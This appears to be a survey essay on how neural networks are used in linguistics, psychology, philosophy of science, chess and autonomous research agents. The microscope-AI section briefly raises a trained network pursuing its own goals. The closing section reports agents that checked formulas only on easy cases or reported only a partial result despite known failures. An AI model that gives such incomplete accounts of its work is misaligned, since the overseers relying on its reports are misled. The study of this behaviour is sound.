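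That count treats a tiny difference the same as a large one, and the researchers appear to have trained only one network per version. They acknowledge that dividing text into words differently from Kallini and colleagues could affect the results, but argue that a good measure of human-like bias shouldn't depend on such details. The network's architecture also matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports limited evidence that GPT-2 learns English more efficiently than some impossible versions of it, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, show little difference.

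Model size may matter more. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned much larger models on altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered English than on the matching version of English.

| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
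| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Word hop | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Jia and colleagues believe that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. A simpler explanation is that larger models are closer to the perfect learner, which would learn every rule-based reordering as easily as English and have more difficulty only with the random shuffle. Either way, the preference for human languages seems to fade as models improve, much as Chomsky predicted. However, Llama and Qwen had been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before the experiment, so they weren't learning a first language, just as a fluent English speaker learning to read English backwards isn't.

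Humans may not clearly pass the test either. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Futrell and Mahowald cite the study as evidence that people can learn such rules. Ziv and colleagues cite it because the possible and impossible rules activated different brain regions.

### Why languages are as they are

A generative theory rules out some languages. In Kodner and colleagues' example, agreement follows the structure of a sentence, so no language should make its verb agree with whatever noun comes third. A model that has learned English agreement makes no such prediction about other languages.

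Piantadosi responds that Newton's laws are good science even though they don't explain why those laws hold and not others. He also doubts many claimed universals of language. He estimates that showing statistically that a feature is universal would take around 500 independent languages, which is probably more than exist. He expects explanations to come from communication, culture and the limits of memory instead of an innate grammar.

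Kallini and colleagues suggest information locality as one such explanation. Words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages, and GPT-2 learns such patterns more easily. This explanation fits the results for local shuffles, including those of Ziv and colleagues. It would explain why languages keep related words together, but probably not why they avoid rules such as full reversal, which leaves neighbouring words next to each other.

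### The middle position

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), rejecting both the view that linguists can learn nothing about language from language models and the view that the models have made linguistic theory useless. Their 2026 article responds to 25 commentaries on the earlier paper.

Futrell and Mahowald regard a language model as a model system, like a laboratory animal, for studying how a learner can acquire grammar. Linguistic theory supplies the concepts, such as subjects and clauses, for describing what the model has learned. These concepts can be correct even if no single part of a brain or network corresponds to them, just as psychologists can predict behaviour from people's beliefs without locating each belief in the brain. Futrell and Mahowald say that language models have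 not matched linguistic theory at explaining human language.

One commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text on Earth, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists would learn a great deal by examining the aliens even if their brains worked differently. Sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins find it by sound, so a dolphin scientist who studied sharks would learn which parts of the dolphins' method are necessary for hunting.

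Futrell and Mahowald give up less of Chomsky's position on innateness than Piantadosi does. Networks have biases, and human biases may well be innate. But the networks' biases are mostly soft preferences that enough evidence can override, whereas many generative theories assumed strict limits on possible grammars. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz dispute that this is a compromise, calling its centrism an illusion. Futrell and Mahowald do say that the success of language models favours usage-based theories, although they would count it as a striking victory for generative linguistics if the networks turned out to have learned its formal machinery.

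### Centaur

Psychologists are having a similar argument about a model of human choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 experiments. More than 60,000 people had made 10.7 million choices in these experiments, which included gambling, memory and learning tasks. Given the instructions and what has happened so far, Centaur predicts the person's next choice. *Centaur: a model without a theory*, a critique, reports that the model predicted new participants better than existing cognitive models in all but one experiment.

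The usual score for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur averages 0.51 on the "two-step task", which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6.

In that task, a player's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. In either place, a second choice may win a reward. Suppose a player picks A, lands by a rare chance in the place that B usually leads to, and wins. A player who repeats what worked will pick A again, while one who uses the layout of the task will switch to B. People vary between these strategies, and Centaur's simulated players vary in much the same way. The LAPITHS critique objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning with the layout. But the Othello network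 learned to represent a board that nobody built into it, so Centaur could have learned to plan without a built-in mechanism. Settling whether it did would take probes and interventions.

Tests outside the training data exposed clearer differences between Centaur and people. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Every digit stays in the text that Centaur reads, so nothing forces it to forget. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). O'Grady (2025) reports the wider scepticism about Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is heading toward a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the same method could fit data that had nothing to do with people.

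Other researchers suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. Neuroscience News describes a test that replaced the task description with "Please choose option A". Centaur still gave the answers to the original questions.

According to Binz and colleagues, a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step toward a unified theory. Their view resembles Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first and understanding later. Many of the same researchers have since assembled Psych-201, which is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101.

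In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the charge of shortcuts more fully. They trained 14 smaller networks on Psych-101, removed parts of the transcripts, and measured how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

R = (guessing score − score with parts removed) / (guessing score − full score)

If guessing scores 0.69 and a network scores 0.49 with the full transcript and 0.52 with the reduced one, then R is 0.17/0.20, or 85%. Without the instructions, R averaged 84% across 27 experiments and eight networks. It fell to −12% when the researchers also replaced what people had seen and the feedback they had received with vague phrases such as "some points". With only the past choices left, it was −26%.

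Removing the instructions had little effect, which agrees with the earlier test, but the networks clearly used the details of each trial. The negative values also suggest that the altered transcripts disrupted the networks' predictions, since guessing without the missing information could score zero. A network trained on past choices alone might do better, so these results may overstate how much the networks need the other details.

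Network size made little difference on familiar experiments, where a network with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. On 18 new experiments, larger networks did much better than smaller ones, but only three of the 14 networks beat an ordinary language model not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet say that these networks aren't theories of cognition, and propose using them to measure how much of people's behaviour is predictable.

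### Scientific regret minimisation

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so even a perfect theory would mispredict some choices. Psychologists need to know how much of a theory's error comes from this variability and how much a better theory could eliminate.

Suppose 70% of people choose gamble A over gamble B. The best possible prediction is 0.7 for A, and its average score is

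−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61

Guessing scores 0.69, where lower is better. A theory that predicts 0.6 scores 0.63, which is about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the best achievable score, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

Nobody knows in advance that 70% of people would choose option A in a gamble, and a small experiment can't establish it. If ten people face the gamble and seven choose A, a theory that predicts an even split could still be right, because under an even split seven or more would choose A 17% of the time. A network trained on thousands of similar gambles can estimate the percentage more precisely by combining evidence from all of them.

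In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths built a method on this idea called scientific regret minimisation. Researchers train a network on a large set of choices and compare its predictions with those of a readable theory, looking for cases where the network predicts well and the theory doesn't. They revise the theory to cover these cases, then compare the two again. Because they compare the theory with the network's predictions, they spend less time trying to explain random choices.

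Risky choice is a good place to try this because psychologists have many theories of it. In a typical theory, the value of a gamble is

V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + …

where each x is an amount of money, p is its probability, u is how much the person values the amount and w is how much weight she gives to the probability. Suppose u(x) = √x and w(p) = p. A certain $50 is then worth 7.1, while a 60% chance of $100 is worth 6, so the person takes the $50 even though the gamble pays $60 on average.

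As Oh and Gobet recount, Peterson and colleagues trained a network in 2021 on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. It captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered the S-shaped utility curve, u, of prospect theory, a leading account in which each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. But the network's predictions showed that the value people give to an outcome depends on its context. A theory with one fixed curve for u and another for the probability weighting, w, can't reproduce that, so the assumption to revise is that these curves are fixed.

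The method has also worked for a board game. Researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a game where the aim is to get four pieces in a row. They then compared the networks with a theory of how people plan their moves, and found systematic failures in the theory that they couldn't detect from the raw data.

Researchers used Centaur in the same way. A language model had suggested a readable strategy for how people combine several pieces of information to make a decision. The strategy fit the data less well than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then used Centaur to find predictable responses that the strategy had missed. Centaur can do this without new training data, at least for experiments like those in Psych-101.

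A network's accuracy shows only that behaviour is at least that predictable, because a better network might predict it more accurately. The gap between the network's accuracy and a theory's also doesn't determine how to improve the theory, since several theories could make the same improved predictions. And if the network's advantage comes from a person's tendency to repeat the last button she pressed, closing the gap may add little to a theory of how she values money.

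Another approach, GeCCo, uses a language model to write cognitive theories as short programs with adjustable numbers that stand for psychological quantities. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best human-written theories. When a readable program predicts as well as Centaur, comparing the two no longer shows that the program has overall room for improvement, so psychologists need new experiments or a better network to find what it still misses.

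## Can a network that nobody can read explain anything?

Centaur can help psychologists find faults in a theory even though nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions. Philosophers call a method epistemically opaque if its users can't follow the steps that matter to its results. They disagree about whether opacity stops a network from explaining anything, and much of the disagreement is about whether people must understand a model to use it to understand something else.

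### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that people mostly don't need to be able to read a network for it to explain something. She starts with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation, in which coins of two kinds stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them match it and moves if only two do. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

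Someone can run this model with real coins or in any programming language, and ignore each coin's path, and still understand segregation just as well. At first the model explained only how segregation could arise, because nobody had shown that such preferences influence where people actually move. Studies in the early 1990s provided some evidence that they do. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does. She makes an exception for models about which people know only the inputs and outputs. She thinks networks aren't that opaque, because their builders know how training works and can check roughly which parts of an input affected the output.

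She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence linking it to its target |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient (2016) | Which of 78 diseases a patient will develop, from medical records | Partial: the records are medically relevant, but often nobody knows why they predict a disease |
| Skin cancer network (2017) | Whether a mole is a melanoma, from a photograph | Extensive: doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
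| Face network (2018) | Whether someone identifies as gay or straight, from dating photographs | Poor: it partly tracks grooming and the conventions of dating photographs |

Deep Patient was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did little to predict who would become ill. If so, the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The face network could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time when it had five photographs of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation, but the network could also have used how the men posed for their dating-site photographs, which those hormones don't determine.

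Opacity can't account for the differences between these cases. But the skin cancer network is a weak example of an explanatory network. A dermatologist who uses it learns that a mole is probably cancerous, but her understanding of why the mole's appearance matters comes from dermatology. Sullivan recognises the worry that the explanation comes entirely from the outside evidence, and replies that Schelling's model still explains segregation once that evidence is available. That is true because Schelling's model contains a reason that people can state, and nobody has found a comparable reason in the parameters of the skin cancer network.

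### Toy models and thermometers

In later work Sullivan compares networks to toy models, which are very simple and strongly idealised. Though networks are far from simple, she claims they do the same job as toy models, which is to show how something is possible. Deep Patient, for instance, shows that many diseases can be predicted from medical records alone, but it doesn't explain how any particular patient became ill.

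Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a similar view. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a physics model that represents a fluid as points on a grid that change in discrete steps. It reproduces large-scale flows, but anyone who took the grid literally would be wrong about what fluids are made of. Duede thinks scientists generally have no good reason to interpret a network's hidden units more literally than the grid. The experiments on Othello and atomic nuclei provide such a reason for a few networks, but most networks used in science have not been examined in this way.

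*Are the AI models used in science really models?* tests the toy-model view on economics. Economists use networks mainly to predict things, such as the returns on thousands of stocks, and to measure things they can't observe directly. The paper's main example of measurement is a trial in India that paid farmers not to burn the stubble left after a harvest. Signs of burning vanish within days, and the economists didn't know when each farmer would harvest, so they couldn't visit every field in time. They trained a program to find burn scars in satellite images. Burning fell when farmers were offered part of the payment before the harvest, but not when the whole payment came afterward.

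The program supplied the measurements, and the randomised trial supplied the causal finding. The program was a random forest, but other economists use networks on satellite images in the same way. *Are the AI models used in science really models?* concludes that networks in most sciences are measuring instruments, like thermometers. They help people predict and intervene but don't usually explain. This is good evidence against the claim that networks work as toy models throughout science, but weaker evidence about what networks could do, because it is based on how economists currently use them.

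### What the parts stand for

Scientists often learn about the world by reasoning about a model of it, which philosophers call surrogative inference. In the epidemic model described earlier, dI/dt = βSI − γI, so infections fall whenever S is below γ/β. If β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day, the threshold is one half. Because S, β and γ each represent a feature of the epidemic, a health official can conclude that immunising slightly more than half of a fully susceptible population would prevent an epidemic.

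The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that networks allow this kind of reasoning, because their parts lack the necessary content. Changing one parameter out of a hundred million corresponds to no change in an epidemic that anyone can name. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, develops this doubt into an argument about which networks represent the world at all:

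1. A model is a scientific representation if it supports justified surrogative inferences about its target.
2. On "substantive" views, a relation such as similarity justifies these inferences, and scientists establish it by matching parts of the model to parts of the target. People who use generic networks do no such matching, so on these views the networks aren't scientific representations.
3. On "deflationary" views, no such relation is necessary, and representation depends only on how scientists justify their inferences. Generic networks still fall short, because the usual ways of justifying them include giving the model's parts a meaning.
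4. Philosophers could relax this requirement and accept any inference from a network's output to the world. But then nearly anything that makes predictions would qualify, and calling it a representation would say very little.
5. If people design a network around what they know of its domain, they have some reason to believe that it has learned real features of the domain, even when they can't read those features. Such a network can qualify on a deflationary view.

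The third step uses an account by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord (2022), who hold that a scientific community must secure five "entitlements" before it can justify a surrogative inference.

| Entitlement | What it requires | Example from the epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Drawing a conclusion from the model | Working out that infections fall when S is below γ/β |
| Characterisation | Interpreting the model's parts in light of what is known about the target | Taking β to be the rate of infection |
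| Relevance | Showing that the model, interpreted this way, can answer the question despite its idealisations | Arguing that differences between age groups are too small to matter |
| Measurement | Justifying the methods of measurement and the values of the parameters | Estimating β and γ from reliable case counts |
| No defeaters | Having no facts that refute the conclusion or undercut the support for it | Finding no sign that immunity fades within weeks |

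Kieval accepts that people who use generic networks can secure relevance and measurement by choosing suitable data and designs. Derivation is easy, since they read off the output, but they lack characterisation.

His example of a design based on domain knowledge is AlphaFold 2, which builds in the triangle inequality for distances between residues. If residue A is 5 Å from C, and C is 4 Å from B, then A and B can be at most 9 Å apart. This is a reason to trust what the network has learned about distances, but not what it has learned about forces, because the inequality holds for any three points in space. AlphaFold 3, its successor, often left ATP in pockets that had been altered so that they should no longer hold it.

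The orbit experiments support Kieval more clearly, because only the network with some of Newton's laws of motion built in led researchers to the full law of gravitation. But built-in knowledge can be wrong. For example, Newton's third law would have been wrong for the particles in a dusty plasma. Kieval allows for such cases by treating the justification as provisional.

The Othello network is harder to fit into his account. Its design contained no knowledge of the board, but researchers found a representation of the board inside it and changed its moves by editing that representation. Kieval objects that probes and interventions mainly explain a network, not its target. Here the gap between the two is small, because the squares researchers decoded are the squares of the game, and anyone can check them against the rules.

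### Does a forecast explain the storm?

Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks whether the scientist who ran it now understands why the storm happened. He combines several philosophical accounts of understanding into five conditions:

- She has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
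- The explanation is correct, at least in its main respects.
- She accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for example to work out what would have happened in drier air.
- She has good reason to accept it.

The first condition is already hard to meet. Without a closer look inside the network, the scientist can reconstruct its prediction only as a very thin argument: the atmosphere was in state x, it changes as the function f describes, and therefore it will be in state y. The second premise may be true, but it doesn't identify a law or a cause. A conventional forecast can take the same form, except that its f comes from the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe many kinds of moving fluids. A meteorologist may be unable to follow every step of a simulation and still know which laws it contains. Beisbart therefore thinks the main problem is that we lack a description of the network's steps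 in terms of the weather, not that there are too many steps.

The network might contain the laws even if nobody can read it. Beisbart compares the scientist in that case to someone who doesn't know where a party is but trusts that a friend does. The scientist could rerun the network with drier air, but she would then be relying on the computer for an ability that understanding requires her to have.

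He grants that success across an extremely broad range of cases could be evidence that a network had found the relevant laws, but he thinks current networks are too narrow for this argument. FourCastNet supports his caution, since even its good cyclone forecasts violated a basic physical relation.

Lemos and colleagues' orbit network does better on the first condition. Beisbart calls it "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers built so much of Newton's mechanics into it, but he still considers the result a significant achievement.

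Beisbart concludes that someone who only trains and runs an ordinary network typically doesn't understand why its prediction came true. Running it many times with different inputs can help them find an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger did this in 2020 with a random forest model of the Earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included human influences on the climate, but not when they left those influences out, which suggests that human activity is a cause. This inference is sound only if the inputs they changed don't vary together with some other cause that the model omits. It also doesn't show how greenhouse gases trap heat.

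This is a problem for Sullivan's view, because good evidence linking a network to its target may show only that the network tracks correlations. Boge proposed stricter conditions, under which a network might improve understanding if people understand its inputs and outputs, know what it represents, and can match that to a mechanism. Beisbart adds that the network must also use this explanation when it makes the prediction. The pendulum network described earlier shows why this condition matters, since it encoded energy but didn't seem to use it.

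### Networks as models of the visual system

Neuroscientists use networks both as tools for prediction and as models of the brain. Their main example is the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. Networks can predict the responses of neurons in these areas to unfamiliar images much better than traditional models can.

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that networks explain vision the way other simplified models do. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, for example, call them "runnable abstractions", which can capture how the system works without copying every cell. The other camp holds that networks only predict, and that neuroscientists who use them are trying to explain one thing they don't understand with another. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues point out that networks often rely on texture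 where people rely on shape, so a network shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin may answer "elephant".

Colaço and colleagues think the two camps are often answering different questions, so they don't take a side. They ask researchers to specify what they mean by an explanation, which feature of vision they want to explain, and which parts of the network are supposed to explain it. They also ask them to consider how much of the explanation a network provides, and what has to be intelligible to whom. On this approach, a network's reliance on texture counts against it as an account of how people categorise objects, but it might still help explain how some visual neurons respond.

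Specifying the relevant parts also makes a claim easier to test. Some neuroscientists say that successive layers of a network correspond to successive areas of the visual stream. In 2022 Sexton and Love tested this by feeding recorded brain activity into a network. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they fed it into a late layer, evidence against a simple match between layers and areas. Because researchers had said what the layers represented, a step that Kieval finds missing elsewhere, they could discover that this interpretation was partly wrong.

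### Getting an idea and justifying it

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show it is correct. Opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding, as they do with a predicted protein structure, but it does little harm when the output only suggests an idea that they then justify independently.

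One of his cases is a 2021 result about knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. They can describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as a volume, or by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature, σ. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. A network that predicted the signature from the geometry was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. Three of the geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. After finding counterexamples to their first guess, they revised it and proved that, for every knot K of the kind they studied,

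|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

where vol and inj are two other geometric quantities and c is a constant. The signature is therefore about half the slope, and the right-hand side limits the error. The proof makes no use of the network, so it would be just as good if the mathematicians had got the idea some other way.

In the other case, a network from 2018 predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the leading theory. The researchers then looked for physical quantities that matched its predictions. According to the abstract in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *deep learning of aftershock patterns*, they found three measures of stress that each explained more than 98% of the variance in those predictions. Duede presents this as an opaque network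 leading geophysicists to a better theory.

The network turned out to be unnecessary. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, challenged the study, and Synced (2019) reports that they matched its results with a logistic regression that had only two free parameters. A model of that size can be as simple as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

where p is the probability of an aftershock, x is one measured quantity, and a and b are the two parameters. This result fits the earlier finding, since a network whose predictions follow a single measure of stress so closely has little use for its other parameters. Geophysicists can still test whether stress controls aftershocks without trusting either model, as Duede's argument requires. But a formula that anyone could read would have given them the same idea.

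In biology, the possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease is a better example, because researchers got the idea from a network and then tested it without one. Duede's argument helps only when such a test is available. Nobody has experimentally tested most of the protein structures in AlphaFold's database, and Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a good track record alone can't justify relying on a network.

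### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Chess provides evidence that experts can learn from a network even when nobody can state what it has learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without training on any human games. It combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the network's internal representation.

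Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. Their method has four main steps:

1. Start from a chess position, and record the sequence of moves AlphaZero prefers and some worse sequences that its search considered.
2. Look for a direction v in the network's representation that separates them. If z⁺ is the representation at some point in the preferred sequence and z⁻ is the representation at the same point in a worse one, then v · z⁺ must be at least as large as v · z⁻. The method favours directions that use few of the network's numbers.
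3. Keep the direction only if it is teachable and new. It is teachable if another AI system, which lacks the concept, improves after seeing examples of it. It counts as new if it depends on information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
4. Find positions that illustrate the concept and turn them into puzzles.

For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, with z⁺ = (3, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) gives 3 for the preferred sequence and 1 for the worse one, so it passes. The direction (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, so it fails.

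In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The researchers gave such puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, all four did better on others. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement might have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

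The grandmasters learned something closer to a skill than a theory. They learned from examples, and the researchers found it difficult to name the concepts without oversimplifying them. On the pragmatic view, skills and worked examples are part of a theory. A chess player can test her skill by playing, but a biologist with a similar feel for proteins would have to turn it into a definite claim before she could design an experiment.

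Some of what networks learn may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level chess network. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers drive its best play, so its strength may depend on patterns that players have no names for.

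### Microscope AI

The AlphaZero experiment resembles a proposal for making advanced AI safer, known as microscope AI. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks, suggested the idea, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in detail in 2020. People would train a powerful network to predict its domain, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, without ever letting the network act. For instance, chemists could study a network trained on data about battery materials to learn which structures store more charge, then decide what to build.

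One objection is that this would be slow. People would have to learn each idea before using it, so a company that let its AI act directly might get ahead of a more cautious rival. The proposal also needs much better tools for reading networks than researchers have now. Even in chess, with exact rules and some of the world's best players as students, the researchers couldn't put what they found neatly into words.

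A network may be unsafe even if nobody lets it act. Training might produce a network that pursues its own goals, and people who study it might then learn things that serve those goals. Hubinger's version includes a check for this, but the check depends on the same tools for reading networks. AlphaZero would have failed the check because DeepMind trained it to choose winning moves.

Finally, people can misuse what they learn from a network. If a network had learned which mutations help a virus spread, studying it could show someone how to make a more dangerous virus, even if the network only ever made predictions.

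## What have AI scientists found, and how were the findings checked?

Microscope AI would leave the science to people. Other systems do more of the science themselves by proposing hypotheses, choosing tests and interpreting the results. People can check such a system's findings without reading its network if they have an independent test, such as an exact calculation or a laboratory experiment.

### Four kinds of system

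King sorts scientific AI systems by how much of the work they do.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Supports a task, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction | A program that summarises papers |
| Research agent | Plans and carries out computational research in many steps, but need not touch the physical world | A language model that writes and runs its own code to test a formula |
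| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain | Eve, a robot that screens possible drugs |
| AI scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them by computation or experiment, and revises them with some autonomy | Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes |

The categories overlap, but they exclude some famous systems. AlphaFold isn't an AI scientist, because people chose its problem, its training data and its measure of success. Writing a research paper doesn't automatically make a language model an AI scientist either.

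### Adam and the yeast genes

King and his colleagues built Adam in the 2000s. Biochemists knew that some chemical reactions in yeast needed enzymes whose genes nobody had found. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes. It then grew strains that each lacked one of those genes, measured their growth, and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

For example, suppose genes A and B are equally likely to make the missing enzyme, and Adam grows a strain without A. If A is the right gene, the strain has a 0.9 probability of growing slowly. If B is, the probability is 0.2. When the strain does grow slowly, the probability that A is the right gene rises to

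(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If both hypotheses had predicted slow growth equally strongly, the experiment would not have favored either one. Adam therefore looked for experiments for which its hypotheses predicted different results.

In 2009 the researchers reported that Adam had identified the functions of particular genes and that their own experiments had confirmed its conclusions. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. But people had written its model of metabolism, and Adam was limited to hypotheses that the model could express.

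### A formula for water waves

Small waves on deep water pass through one another unchanged, but larger ones exchange energy. Physicists measure how strongly n waves interact by a number called the amplitude. They can compute it exactly for any allowed set of frequencies, using a procedure called Berends–Giele recursion, but the procedure gives them one number at a time and no formula. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026), in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, studied how AI agents find the formula when two of the waves have wavenumbers of one sign and the rest have wavenumbers of the other. (The sign of a wavenumber gives a direction, left or right.)

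Take five waves, and let ω₁ and ω₂ be the frequencies of the first two. By convention, some frequencies are negative. Let a, b and c be the squares of the other three frequencies. Conservation of energy requires all five frequencies to add up to zero, and conservation of momentum requires ω₁² + ω₂² = a + b + c. Let β² be the smaller of ω₁² and ω₂², and let (x)₊ mean x if x is positive and 0 if it isn't. Apart from a common factor, the amplitude is

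Φ = β⁴ − (β² − a)₊² − (β² − b)₊² − (β² − c)₊² + (β² − a − b)₊² + (β² − a − c)₊² + (β² − b − c)₊² − (β² − a − b − c)₊²

The table works this out for three sets of frequencies and compares the answer with the first term alone.

| Five frequencies | β² | a, b, c | First term, β⁴ | Full formula, Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 2, −4, −9 | 1 | 4, 16, 81 | 1 | 1 |
| −4, −5, 1, 2, 6 | 16 | 1, 4, 36 | 256 | 8 |
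| 8, −11, 7, 6, −10 | 64 | 49, 36, 100 | 4,096 | 3,087 |

In the first row, a, b and c are all larger than β², so every correction is zero and the first term is exact. In the second row, two corrections and the term for their overlap are nonzero, giving 16² − 15² − 12² + 11² = 8. The first term alone is 32 times the correct value. In the third row, a and b are each smaller than β², but their sum is larger, so the overlap term is zero and the result is 64² − 15² − 28² = 3,087.

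Each time a term switches on or off, the frequencies have crossed into a region where a different polynomial applies. Someone who tests only frequencies like those in the first row will conclude that β⁴ is the whole answer.

The formula also has a geometric meaning. The amplitude is proportional to the size of a slice through a box with sides a, b and c, cut where the three coordinates add up to β². The researchers call this slice a hydrotope. In the second row, the box measures 1 by 4 by 36. Seen along the longest side, the slice covers the whole 1-by-4 face, so its area from that angle is 4, and Φ is twice that.

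### Why most runs stopped early

The formula was first found in a March 2026 session in which a researcher sent three prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over about an hour. In the first prompt, the researcher suggested the one-term formula and asked Claude to test it. In the second, the researcher asked for a formula that didn't depend on the order or signs of the frequencies. In the third, the researcher told Claude to return to the case that had failed and guess the formula there. Claude then found the full sum and checked it against exact values.

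Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without the follow-up prompts by giving six agents a single prompt each, under three conditions. The formula was not yet public, and they barred the agents from searching the internet. In one condition, the prompt included a true hint that different polynomials apply in different regions. In another, it included a false hint that one ratio of polynomials covers every case, and advice not to test near the boundaries.

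| Prompt | Complete formula | Most of the formula | One region only | No correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 18 runs found a formula that was correct in at least some cases, but only four found the one that holds in all cases, and all four had been given the true hint. The agents could compute exact amplitudes in every run, so they could have caught their own mistakes.

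Some agents tested their formula only on the kinds of frequencies they had used to build it. Without a hint, OpenAI's Codex 5.5 came close to the full formula but left out the rule that sets negative brackets to zero. Its tests never included a case where the rule mattered, such as the third row of the earlier table. In that row, the overlap bracket is 64 − 49 − 36 = −21, and squaring it would wrongly add 441 to the answer.

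Other agents gave up on a combined formula when it failed. One version of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a combined formula that matched 227 of 233 test points. It could have used the six failures to find the missing condition, but it reported only the formula for the simplest region. Some agents given the false hint kept fitting ratios of polynomials after exact calculations had ruled them out.

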